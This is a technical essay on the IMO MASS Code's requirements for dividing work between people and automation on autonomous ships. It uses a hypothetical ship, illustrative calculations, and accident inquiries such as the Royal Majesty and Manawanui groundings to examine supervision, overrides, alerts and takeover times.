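A duty engineer asleep in a cabin cannot supervise the restart, because the sequence has to finish in 45 seconds and the engineer could not correct it in time. Under IMO's definition of an agent, software can supervise, so a separate unit can do it, for example by starting the emergency generator if the voltage does not return. The unit needs its own sensors and power supply, because otherwise a fault in the main system may disable it too.

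IMO also expects the crew and remote operators always to be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. For the restart, a person can realistically take over only after the automatic sequence has succeeded or failed. The specification should state this limit and the condition the plant will be in at that point.

### What the ship's record has to show

The record attached to the ship's certificate sets out the modes of operation in one table per voyage phase, with columns for who performs each function, who supervises it, and where each of them is. Part of the *Alder*'s table for a sea passage might look like this:

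| Function | Mode | Performed by, and where | Supervised by, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 1: autonomous | Navigation software, on board | Remote navigator, ashore |
| Collision avoidance | 2: autonomous, data link lost | Navigation software, on board | Deck officer, on the bridge |
| Collision avoidance | 3: manual | Deck officer, on the bridge | Master, on board |
| Main engine | 1: remotely operated | Remote engineer, ashore | Duty engineer, on call on board |
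| Electrical power | 1: autonomous | Power management system, on board | Monitoring unit, then duty engineer, on board |

The applicant should include the manual row, because the ship will be under manual control after every takeover. The row is debatable because a mode of operation is either autonomous or remotely operated, and an officer steering by hand is neither.

Other provisions of the Code limit what may go in the table. A remote operator should have only tasks that can be done safely from the centre, which rules out freeing a stuck valve. Only one location may have control at a time, and both the ship and the centre must show clearly which one has it. Only the operator in charge of a task should be able to acknowledge its alerts, so when supervision passes from the remote navigator to the deck officer, the alerts must move too. Otherwise an alarm could sound ashore but not on the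 bridge, even if the table is correct.

The table has one cell for who performs each function, so it cannot clearly show how work is divided in the strait in fog, where software tracks the ships and the officer decides. That division belongs in the task allocation summary.

### The task allocation summary and workload

The task allocation summary describes how people and systems divide functions and tasks in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The applicant submits it for preliminary approval of the design and again for final approval, and updates it if the approved concept changes later. The Administration takes the summary into account when setting the minimum crew, and the crew's additional training has to cover the tasks assigned to them in it.

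The Code counts degraded states as normal operation and does not define "abnormal", though anyone on the *Alder*'s bridge would call it abnormal when fog blocks the cameras' view. An applicant could avoid confusion by listing degraded and fallback states separately under the "abnormal" heading.

The summary should concentrate on control actions, and it should allow the Administration to evaluate each person's expected workload and "cognitive support", meaning the help the system gives that person in understanding the situation. IMO sets no method and no limit. The simplest measure is the share of time that a person's tasks take up:

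workload = (number of times each task occurs × minutes it takes, added over all tasks) / minutes available

With invented figures for the officer on the *Alder*'s bridge in the busy strait, the result depends heavily on the period chosen.

| Officer's task | Minutes each time | Times in a routine hour | Times in the ten minutes after a generator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check an avoiding turn | 2 | 6 | 1 |
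| Scan the radar and the view outside | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Handle a radio call | 1.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Handle an alert | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Check the steering and speak to the engineer | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Workload** | | **48 of 60 minutes, or 80%** | **14 of 10 minutes, or 140%** |

An applicant who reported only the hourly average would miss the overload. The remedy might be a second person on the bridge throughout the strait, or software that delays non-urgent alerts. A low figure does not guarantee safety either, because a navigator ashore who is busy for three minutes an hour may stop paying attention. The measure also counts easy and hard minutes equally, so it can help find bad allocations but cannot prove that an allocation is good.

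### How class societies describe the same arrangement

Classification societies summarise the division in a notation, a short code added to the ship's class certificate. Under the American Bureau of Shipping's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024), a ship that software navigates while people on board and ashore check it at set intervals would have the notation AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2). "NAV" is one of eleven function categories. "OP" means a supervisor on board and "RO" a remote one. The number shows how often the function needs supervision: 1 means continuously, 2 at set intervals, and 3 only when needed. The REMOTE-CON notation covers functions that a person controls from elsewhere.

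The society uses almost the same four parts as IMO, calling them monitoring, analysis, decision and action. Its definition of an autonomous function is narrower because machines must perform all four. It classes autopilots and the automatic starting of standby pumps as ordinary automation, settling a case that the Code leaves open. But it also gives the AUTONOMOUS notation to "semi-autonomous" functions, in which people share the decision or the action, so the notation alone does not show who decides.

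| | Record under the IMO Code | Notation from the American Bureau of Shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Each function, in each phase and mode | Each function category on the ship |
| Supervisor | Person or software | Person |
| Supervisor's location | Stated | Stated |
| Attention required | No separate entry | Continuous, periodic or as needed |
| Consequence of failure | Covered in the risk assessment | Category noted on the class certificate |

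An applicant would benefit from adding the attention level to the supervision column of IMO's table. For the *Alder*, "remote navigator, ashore, continuous" and "remote navigator, ashore, when called" describe two very different watches. For periodic supervision, the society lets the ship's operator set the interval but requires the operator to record it in the concept of operations. "Periodic" on a certificate could therefore mean every five minutes or every hour.

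DNV's notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships (AROS) took effect in January 2025 and cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. For each function, DNV distinguishes remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy, and indicates whether control is on board, off the ship or a mixture. Because DNV grades how much the software does and the American Bureau of Shipping grades how closely someone has to watch it, neither grade can be converted into the other. An owner moving a ship between the two societies would have to go back to the task allocation summary.

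### Giving each task to whichever agent does it better

None of these forms tells the designer who ought to do what. The classic answer comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited. It compares people with the machines of the time in eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce in full. In shortened form:

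| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
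| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Engineers later called this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Taken literally, it means automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to people. On the *Alder*, software would restart the pumps and calculate passing distances, while people would recognise a trawler's lights and use the radio to agree on how to handle an awkward crossing. The MEGURI2040 ships divide the work in much the same way.

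De Winter and Dodou base their defence of the list on that match. They argue that the list has lasted because it is simple and captures the main regularity in how people automate, which is that designers hand over a function when the machine surpasses the human. But they defend it as a theory that explains allocations designers have already made, and explicitly not as a guide for engineering decisions, which is what a specifier needs.

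The list doesn't help when both people and machines can do a task, or when neither can. Either can hold a straight course in the open sea, and perhaps neither can reliably find a low fibreglass boat at night in rough water. In the second case the ship should slow down or stay away, because assigning the task to one or the other doesn't solve the problem. The list also assigns each task only once, but on the *Alder*, fog changes whether a person or a machine is the better navigator.

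The list's left-hand column is also out of date in places. De Winter and Dodou acknowledged in 2011 that computers could already learn from examples and surpass people at recognising faces under some conditions, and software has advanced enormously since. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, a paper on warships, still call the list "remarkably relevant". This is easier to accept for improvised repairs in an engine room than for recall or inductive reasoning. The allocation on a particular ship should depend on what its installed and approved system has achieved in tests, not on what software can do in general. Without microphones, for example, a ship's system cannot detect a fog signal, however capable its software is.

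### Automating a task changes the person's job

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the method of listing who does what. They argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so it is not a simple substitution, as such a list implies, in which a machine takes over part of the work and leaves the rest as it was. They would ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together".

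On *Viking Sky*, for example, the oil-level alarms took over part of the work of watching the tanks but created a new job for the engineers, managing the alarms, which they did partly by lowering the trigger levels. A table dividing tasks between people and machines would have listed a machine watching the oil level and a person topping it up, but not the work of managing the alarms.

Frizell and Weir describe a designer who starts with a team in which each operator controls one subtask with some help from software. To save crew, the designer automates two of the subtasks and has one person monitor both. That person now has a job that neither operator had before and that people do badly, which is watching a process they no longer control. On paper, the plan appears only to remove one job and shrink another. The change is much harder to spot in a whole ship than in a team of three.

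Fitts and his co-authors anticipated many of these problems. Their report advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. It also warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their skill, and it recommended giving people active roles. These warnings attracted far less attention than the report's list, and Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that making a list had been a trap. However, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the discipline he helped to found also tried to make people perform more reliably, like machines, through training, design and automation.

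The critics' goal of "getting along" is hard to put in a specification. De Winter and Dodou cite Lintern's reply that researchers who abandon function allocation cannot expect engineers to listen, and Sheridan's remark that nobody has yet defined human-machine cooperation in useful terms. The dispute is partly academic for ships under the MASS Code, because applicants for a certificate have to state who does what.

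Fitts's method is now useful mainly for ruling agents out. For example, no engineer can get from a cabin to the switchboard and restore power in 45 seconds, and no remote operator can tighten a leaking pipe joint. Where both agents can do a task well enough, the comparison helps little more, and the designer should consider how each choice affects the person's remaining job. Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging an allocation first by its effects on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

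Suppose an upgrade allows the *Alder*'s software to recognise ships' lights as well as the remote navigator can. Performance then gives no reason to prefer either one. If the software takes over the task, the ship can tolerate a lost data link, but the navigator has almost nothing to do and loses a reason to study the traffic all night. One solution is to let the software do the work and have the navigator classify a few ships each hour before seeing the software's answer. A designer working only from Fitts's list would not add this task, because the ship does not strictly need it.

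The effects of such a choice are hard to predict from a model. In their reply to Kaber's comments on research into levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also agree that research should move from artificial situations towards the problems designers face. The four parts are therefore a good way to record an allocation, but only trials with real operators can show whether the allocation works.

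### How Norwegian ships have divided the work

Norwegian operators are trying out new divisions of work in daily service. The grocery distributor ASKO built the electric cargo ferry *Marit* to cross the Oslofjord without a crew. Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that in mid-2026, while the ferry awaited final approval, it had two people on board who could take control if necessary.

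By then three Norwegian ships were sailing without a chief engineer on board, and one chief engineer in a remote operations centre oversaw all three. The next goal was approval to move the navigator ashore, followed by the captain. Krogness does not name the ships, but they are probably *Marit*, its sister ship *Therese* and the container ship *Yara Birkeland*, since Massterly, the company that manages all three, took part in the research. If so, the two people on *Marit* would be a navigator and a captain, and the other two ships would also still have had both on board.

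| Ship | On board in mid-2026 | Ashore | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marit* | Two people | Probably the shared chief engineer | Awaiting final approval to sail without crew |
| *Therese* | Probably a navigator and a captain | Probably the shared chief engineer | Navigator's move ashore probably not yet approved |
| *Yara Birkeland* | Probably a navigator and a captain | Probably the shared chief engineer | Navigator's move ashore probably not yet approved |
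| *Reach Remote 1* | Nobody | Remote operators | Already working uncrewed |

The engineer was a natural choice to move ashore first. Engine automation has a longer record than navigation automation, and a battery-powered ship has no heavy fuel to heat and clean. *Marit* is also never far from a quay where someone can board to make repairs. A diesel ship on a three-week crossing has none of these advantages, so the Norwegian arrangement is weak evidence that such a ship's engineer could also move ashore.

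*Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed, has gone further because it does a different job. It replaces much larger offshore ships, and Krogness puts the savings at 90 per cent of emissions and 75 per cent of crew. A cargo ship cannot shrink in the same way because it still has to carry the cargo. Its owner gains less from just moving the crew ashore, and so needs each shore crew to look after several ships.

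The SEAMLESS research project demonstrated this kind of fleet operation in the Oslofjord in late May 2026. Its shore crew normally sees only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and switches their screens to a full view of that ship. Software therefore selects and analyses information for the crew as well as for the ship. Until an alert arrives, the crew is almost passive and may never see a problem that the software overlooks.

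The account comes from SINTEF, the research institute that coordinated the technical side of the demonstration, and includes no figures on alerts, interventions or workload. The chief engineer has moved ashore, but physical work such as checking a leak or resetting a breaker must still be done on board, and SINTEF does not say who now does it. Either the two people on board do it on top of their own duties, or it waits until the ship reaches the quay. The task allocation summary for each ship should record which.

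## What a supervisor must be able to do, and why supervision fails

A task allocation summary can name a supervisor for every function and still leave open whether that person could catch a mistake. In the MASS Code, IMO covers this under "human oversight and control". Every crew member or remote operator responsible for managing the ship's operation should be able to:

- understand and interpret the system's outputs
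- supervise the system and, "as appropriate", verify its decisions
- intervene or override the system if required

Overriding means taking over a function that is running autonomously or remotely. An officer on the *Alder*'s bridge can therefore override the remote navigator as well as the software.

### Testing the three abilities

IMO's software chapter asks for accurate, timely and unambiguous information, indicators of task status, and a takeover quick enough to minimise risk and disruption. It sets no numbers and names no tests. For the *Alder*, a specifier might write the following, with invented figures:

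| Ability | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | The navigator knows at any moment what is steering, what it will do next and where its position data come from | Stop a simulated watch at random moments, blank the screens and ask; 19 answers in 20 must be right |
| Verify | The navigator can check position, heading and traffic against a source the software does not use | Let the software's position drift by half a mile an hour; the navigator must notice before the error reaches two miles |
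| Override | One action gives the officer the rudder, with no menu or password | Freeze the navigation computer and have the officer steer; the rudder must start moving within two seconds |

The drift test has to come unannounced in the middle of a long, dull watch, because a navigator who expects a fault will look for one. It also needs many repetitions, because even if navigators notice all 30 planted faults, their true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095).

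### An override that works when the computer does not

For navigation, IMO adds that the means of override should be simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls, and able to give control immediately. The machinery chapter has no matching paragraph, so only the general provisions cover engine override. The *Dali*'s officers had six seconds to cancel an engine shutdown, so engine requirements should include the same three conditions.

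Independence is the easiest of the three conditions to get wrong. A "manual" button on the navigation computer's touchscreen is not independent, because it freezes when the computer does. The override needs its own power supply and its own path to the rudder.

The conditions conflict when the override comes from ashore. The command has to cross the data link, and the ship has to check who sent it, or an intruder could use the override to seize the ship. Both steps take time and can fail. The best available option is probably a separate controller on board that receives the command and bypasses the navigation software. The specification should then state the delay and that the remote override will not work if the link is lost.

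Two people may also try to take control at the same time. IMO allows only one location to have control at a time but does not specify whether the bridge or the remote centre has priority. On the *Alder*, the bridge should have priority whenever an officer is there, because that officer can see out of the window and steer without a communications link.

### Alerts that a person can use

Nobody can watch every reading, so most supervision starts with an alert. Chapter 13 of the Code builds on IMO's existing standard for bridge alerts, which ranks them from cautions through warnings and alarms to emergency alarms. The main additions and principles are these:

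- One situation should produce no more than one alert, "if practicable".
- An alert should contain enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose an action.
- The system should keep the number of alerts low, especially those of high priority.
- The sound should lead the operator to the station that handles the function.
- A station that shows alerts from several ships should be able to sort them by ship and hand one ship's alerts to another station.
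- An abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship counts as an alarm.

"If practicable" weakens the first rule where it matters most, since a blackout can set off hundreds of alarms, as it did on *Viking Sky*. A tester can open the *Alder*'s main breaker and count the alarms. The target would be one alarm, "main supply lost", with the stopped pumps and fans listed beneath it. But grouping could also hide an unrelated fault, such as a generator losing oil pressure in the same minute. The test should therefore include a second, independent fault, which must appear separately.

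Sorting alerts by ship helps a remote engineer watching three sister ships avoid confusing them. "Generator 2, low oil pressure" is useless until the engineer knows which ship it came from. The rule on shared situations groups related alerts that sorting would separate. For example, a faulty software update could cause one minor alert on each ship, and only someone who saw all three together would recognise the pattern.

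IMO also expects the master to receive alerts at all times. Taken literally, this would mean waking the master for every caution. A workable interpretation is that the master's display shows every alert but only alarms sound in the cabin. The applicant should get the Administration to agree to this interpretation.

### The argument that an override makes automation safe

Designers often defend imperfect automation by pointing out that a person can always step in. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

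1. When the automation makes a dangerous error, the supervisor notices.
2. The supervisor has enough time to act.
3. The supervisor judges the situation better than the machine does.
4. The supervisor has controls that work, and uses them correctly.

If all four hold, the person corrects the error and the ship is safe. The trouble is that they have to hold together. If each holds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it did, all four hold only about two times in three (0.9⁴ = 0.66). People can also intervene when the software was right, so:

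accidents = dangerous errors × (1 − share caught) + harmful interventions

Suppose the *Alder*'s software makes ten dangerous errors a year and the crew catches 66 per cent, leaving 3.4 uncaught. An upgrade cuts the errors to two a year, and the designer, assuming the same catch rate, predicts that 0.7 will go uncaught. But a crew that sees an error only twice a year may be less alert and less practised. If it catches only 40 per cent, 1.2 go uncaught. The upgrade is still worth having, but it reduces uncaught errors by less than the designer predicted, and the safety case underestimates those that remain by nearly half.

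How much time people need is a subject of its own. The other premises fail in ways that two official inquiries document closely.

### Noticing: Bainbridge and the *Royal Majesty*

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervisors miss faults. A designer automates a task because people are unreliable at it, then leaves people the parts the designer could not automate, chiefly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. When little happens on a display, even a motivated person cannot watch it attentively for much more than half an hour. Skills also fade without use, so the person taking over is out of practice when something unusual has gone wrong. Adding an alarm doesn't remove the need for monitoring, because someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure attention either, since people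 can write down numbers without taking in what they mean.

In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) expects remote operations centres to reproduce several of these ironies, including operators losing skills and no longer following what the ship is doing.

Twelve years after Bainbridge's paper, the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* illustrated almost every step of its argument. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed and ignores wind and current. The ship drifted steadily west until it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket the next evening, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian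 Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the time the error went unnoticed at more than 34 hours, though its listed times add up to a little over 33.

The ship had several safeguards, and each had a gap.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Sound from the GPS receiver | It lasted one second, in the chart room behind the bridge console |
| "DR" and "SOL" on the receiver's screen | The letters were small, and no officer noticed them |
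| Data flag marking the position as invalid | The autopilot, from another manufacturer, did not check it |
| Alarm for a doubtful position | It compared the receiver's dead reckoning with the autopilot's own, from the same heading and speed inputs |
| Hourly positions plotted by hand | The officers took them from the same GPS receiver |
| Depth alarm | Set to zero instead of the usual three metres |

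The officers knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant, but when they read the coordinates off that small screen every hour, they paid no attention to the letters beside them. Bainbridge noted that people keeping logs can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and found the officers' certificates in order. The receiver had worked well for three and a half years, and they had come to rely on the alarm as their main check, although it was meant as a backup.

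Evidence from outside the system also reached the bridge, but the officers interpreted it to match the map. The chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When lookouts reported red lights that should not have been visible from the lanes, and later blue and white water dead ahead, the second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

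A second position receiver, using a land-based radio system called Loran-C, was showing the right position when the ship grounded. The NTSB concluded that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the two receivers and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. The ship drifted 17 miles off course in 33 hours, or about half a knot, which the crew could not feel but the autopilot could easily have measured. The two receivers normally agreed to within about a mile, so an alarm set to a two-mile difference would have sounded after roughly four hours if the drift was steady, more than a day before the grounding.

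For the *Alder*, "verify" therefore means to check something against a source that shares no input with it. The specifier can trace each display and alarm back to its sensors and strike out any check that depends on the same sensor as the thing it checks.

Supervision works better against a sudden, visible fault, such as one that swings the bow, than against a slow drift while the map display looks correct. The NTSB also investigated the grounding of the *Sage Catherine Lane*, whose captain left the wheelhouse with the autopilot on in a narrow entrance channel. The autopilot failed and turned the rudder to port. The NTSB found that the captain could have responded and taken control if he had stayed.

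### Knowing what is steering: the *Manawanui*

The New Zealand navy's survey ship *Manawanui* ran onto a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 and sank the next day. All 75 people on board got off safely. The crew had noticed that something was wrong, and the controls were working, but nobody on the bridge realised that the autopilot was still steering.

*Court of Inquiry*, the New Zealand Defence Force's final report on the loss of the *Manawanui*, reconstructs the last minutes from the ship's voyage recorder. The ship steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in any direction.

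| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship goes into autopilot, heading towards the reef |
| 18:13:36 | Two people on the bridge discuss drills for machinery breakdowns |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch tries to turn to starboard; the thrusters hold the old heading |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm sounds on the electronic chart; nobody mentions it |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
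| 18:17:00 | The controls call for full power astern; the thrusters still push ahead |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Someone disengages the autopilot, and full control returns |

The officer spoke up 70 seconds after the first failed turn, and the ship struck two minutes later. The crew thought thruster control had failed, according to the chief of navy, Garin Golding, quoted by the German broadcaster DW. Even for that failure, the first step of the drill was to take the ship out of autopilot, which nobody did.

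The mistake was easy to keep making because the controls partly worked. The officer's orders for more power took effect but the orders to change direction did not, so an attempt to stop the ship sped it up from about six knots. The steering had also switched between hand and autopilot four times in nine minutes. Even the investigators had to infer the mode from how the thrusters moved on the recording.

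A second person was there to supervise the officer, but NZDF found that the supervisor's role was not clearly defined and that the supervisor had not finished the thruster training or qualified on that ship. A supervisor with the same gap in knowledge as the officer provides little extra protection, much as a second dead-reckoned position provided little on the *Royal Majesty*.

The MASS Code only partly covers this case. IMO expects remote operators to know which systems they can control and from where someone is exercising control. On the *Manawanui* that place was the bridge throughout, and a display showing "bridge" would have been correct and no help. The Code's "indicators of task status" could include the steering mode, but a specification should say so outright. It could add two requirements:

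- The mode appears on or next to the steering control itself, in the same form on every ship.
- If anyone moves a control that is not in command, an alert at that control names what is.

The words "on every ship" matter because crews move between ships. Golding said in NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) that people had to adapt to new procedures each time they changed ships. A remote navigator might change ships several times in one watch.

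Alternatively, any firm movement of the control lever could disengage the autopilot. On the *Manawanui*, this would probably have let the crew turn the ship at the first attempt, since the inquiry found no evidence of a steering or control failure. But someone could knock the lever by accident and leave the ship with nobody steering. A loud announcement at each change between autopilot and manual control reduces that risk, and on balance this design looks safer near a reef, where people reach for the lever in a hurry.

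### Who judges better

Porathe points out that removing people to avoid their errors also removes their ability to recover a situation by ingenuity, so the net effect is not obvious. The usual argument for automation is that people judge badly. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* repeats an estimate that human error causes 89 to 96 per cent of collisions, but that figure leaves out the accidents people prevented.

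A person who overrides the automation may also be wrong. Before the final report on *Viking Sky* came out, Porathe argued that the crew should have been able to defer the engine shutdowns, but deferring them would probably not have saved the ship. Porathe is a specialist who had four years to think about that override, and an engineer with four seconds to decide can certainly misjudge one too.

Bainbridge saw a deeper difficulty, which is that a person has no good basis for rejecting a computer's decisions if the designer installed it because it decides better than a person. The third premise is therefore most secure where the supervisor has information the software lacks. The *Alder*'s navigator can recognise a trawler's lights and hear a radio call, and can sensibly overrule the planner on those grounds. The navigator is more likely to make things worse by overruling it on passing distances,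 which both work out from the same radar. For each function, the specification should list the information that is available to the supervisor but not to the software. Where the list is empty, the override is useful only against gross failures, such as a ship turning in circles.

### "Always able and prepared to take over"

IMO says that crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task", because operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations. Those limitations are real and mean that the software needs a backup, but they don't show that a person can serve as one.

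Both inquiries are evidence against reading "always" literally. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had valid certificates, had slept and were on watch, yet for 33 hours they were not in a position to correct the autopilot. Fatigue was not a factor on the *Manawanui* either, and its officer was trying to turn the ship. If people on the bridge could not meet the standard, an officer asleep on call or a navigator ashore overseeing several ships will not always meet it.

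The demand makes more sense as a duty on the designer and the company. Elsewhere in the Code, IMO says that operators should have ample time and sufficient information to take control, and that watchkeeping duties should be designed to maintain attentiveness. Together, these provisions mean that an applicant should show, for each scenario, who is ready to take over which function and what keeps that person ready. If nobody is ready to take over a function, the automation has to keep the ship safe alone. Porathe also concludes that automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator.

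### Remedies for inattention and lost skill

Porathe sketches a screen for an operator just called in by an alarm. It shows the type of situation, the weather, the software's planned action, a countdown to that action, and alternatives the operator can choose with one click. The order is sensible, but as Porathe acknowledges, the software must first have identified the situation correctly. On the *Royal Majesty*, the automation detected nothing wrong, so the screen would not have appeared. The screen is also still a concept, and an owner needs to know how many more faults people catch with it than without it.

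**Explanations from the system.** IMO wants software to be explainable at all stages, and the *Review* collects 100 maritime studies on this and related subjects. The *Review* proposes estimating the operator's mental state and adjusting the explanation to it, to lower the operator's load and speed up takeovers. An explanation such as "other ship must give way; holding course" lets a navigator spot a misapplied rule. It doesn't help the navigator spot bad data, because the software builds the explanation from the same inputs as the decision. On the *Royal Majesty*, an explanation based on the false position would only have made the map more persuasive. Explanations should therefore include where the data came from, for example "position estimated, no satellite fix since 12:52".

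**Watch alarms.** SOLAS already requires most merchant ships to carry an alarm that the officer must respond to every few minutes, and that alerts someone else if the officer doesn't. This works against sleep, but a response shows only that someone pressed a button or moved. It would not have revealed the problem on the *Royal Majesty*, whose officers were awake and plotting positions. A more demanding version would require the officer to look at the instruments, for example by entering the distance to the nearest ship on the raw radar, and would check the answer. Occasionally planting false contacts on the remote navigator's screen would go further, because the company could then track how many are detected. The false contacts must disappear as soon as a real alert arrives so that the test does not become a hazard.

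**Planned manual practice.** Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. Porathe doubts that remote operators who lost their ship-handling skill long ago could control a ship entirely by hand, and prefers that they set a heading and speed or drag a waypoint. This requires less skill, but it doesn't work when the automation that carries out the order has failed.

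The *Alder*'s deck officers could steer by hand for 20 minutes of each watch in open water. This would maintain their feel for the ship, but it would not teach them to recognise a stuck autopilot or a false position, which are the skills the two accidents called for. Drills for such faults are hard to run on board near land. On the day of the grounding, the *Manawanui*'s crew had planned to practise responses to engineering failures but did not, because the reef was too close. These faults are better practised in a simulator, where the mode display can be wrong, the position can drift, and the officers get no warning of which fault is coming.

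## How long a person needs to take over, and how many ships one person can watch

An officer who can recognise a fault and has working controls still has to reach them in time. The time available depends on the automation and the surroundings, and the time needed depends on where the officer is and what else they are doing. Rødseth and colleagues defined both times so that a designer can compare them.

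### The response deadline and the maximum response time

The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep a process safe without human help in a given operating scenario. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest time the operator needs in that scenario to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act.

When the software calls for help, it can keep the ship safe at least until T_DL, and the operator will be ready by T_MR at the latest. If T_MR is the longer of the two, there may be a period in which neither can keep the ship safe. An operator may therefore leave the controls only if

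T_DL > T_MR

The rule compares the shortest deadline with the longest response time, T_MR. If a designer used the average response time instead and set the deadline just above it, the operator could respond too late in up to half of all calls. The deadline must also be measured from the alert, because if the software takes two minutes to conclude that it cannot resolve an encounter, the operator cannot use those two minutes.

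Rødseth and colleagues divide both automation and human control into four degrees.

| Degree | Automation | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low: T_DL is zero | None: nobody will respond |
| 1 | Partial: keeps control for a while but cannot calculate how long | Available: more than about 20 minutes, such as a sleeping crew |
| 2 | Constrained: calculates the deadline and alerts the operator that far ahead | Discontinuous: more than about one minute, such as someone awake on another task |
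| 3 | Full: no deadline | Continuous: about zero, with the operator at the controls |

They call the 20 minutes and the one minute rough indications that depend on a ship's procedures. Both figures are lower limits ("more than about"), but the rule requires an upper limit. Whoever writes the requirements therefore has to set a maximum time for the particular ship and show that its crew can meet it.

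Combining the degrees gives four working arrangements:

- **Operator exclusive:** the operator stays at the controls.
- **Operator assisted:** the operator stays nearby and judges how long it is safe to step away.
- **Autonomous control:** the operator may be away for a known time, because T_DL exceeds T_MR.
- **Full autonomy:** nobody is at the controls, and the automation handles every expected event.

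"Operator assisted" is the hardest to defend in a safety case, because the operator has to guess a limit that the software cannot calculate. The captain of the *Sage Catherine Lane* guessed wrong and left the wheelhouse in a narrow channel.

Each function has its own deadline, and Rødseth and colleagues use the shortest one for the ship as a whole:

T_DL (ship) = the smallest T_DL of any function

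The specification should compare how long each function stays safe with how long the person responsible for it needs to take over. A single comparison for the whole ship works if one person looks after everything, but on the *Alder* an officer takes over navigation and an engineer takes over the engine. Suppose navigation is safe for 12 minutes and the officer needs ten, while the engine is safe for four minutes and the engineer needs three. Both will be in time, but comparing the ship's shortest safe time, four minutes, with the officer's ten would suggest that the arrangement fails.

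### An encounter the software cannot resolve

Suppose the *Alder*'s planner detects a ship on a collision course and finds no acceptable manoeuvre, perhaps because every turn leads towards a third vessel. The time left for a person to take over is:

time left = (detection range − last safe action range) / closing speed

The last safe action range is the distance at which a person's manoeuvre can still prevent the collision, so it already allows for the time the ship takes to turn. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the alert sounds as soon as the software detects the other ship.

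| | Open sea | Busy strait | Port approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection range | 8 nautical miles | 2 nautical miles | 0.3 nautical miles |
| Last safe action range | 2 nautical miles | 0.5 nautical miles | 0.1 nautical miles |
| Closing speed | 30 knots | 18 knots | 12 knots |
| **Time left** | **12 minutes** | **5 minutes** | **1 minute** |
| Officer asleep (T_MR 20 minutes) | 8 minutes late | 15 minutes late | 19 minutes late |
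| Officer awake on another task (T_MR 1 minute) | In time | In time | No margin, so the rule fails |

On the open sea, then, the officer may do paperwork in the cabin but may not sleep. Slowing down would give a sleeping officer more time to take over, but not enough. Even if the *Alder* could cut the closing speed to 20 knots at once, the officer would have 18 minutes but need 20.

In the port approach, a person needs one minute to take over and has only one minute to do it. Any time the software spends confirming the track reduces the time available, so someone has to be at the controls throughout.

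The 12-minute figure also depends on the radar detecting the other ship at eight miles. If the system first detects a fibreglass boat at three miles, with a closing speed of 20 knots and a last safe action range of one mile, only six minutes are available. Since T_DL is the shortest time for the scenario, the open-sea deadline in waters with such boats is six minutes, even if the system detects tankers much earlier.

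### How long people take

Taking over from an automated system is similar to what ships' masters do when a watch officer calls them to the bridge. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 masters how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation (*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, 2025).

| | Average time needed | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls in general | 2.9 minutes (longest answer 10) | Not asked |
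| Routine calls in general | 6.1 minutes (longest answer 30) | Not asked |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

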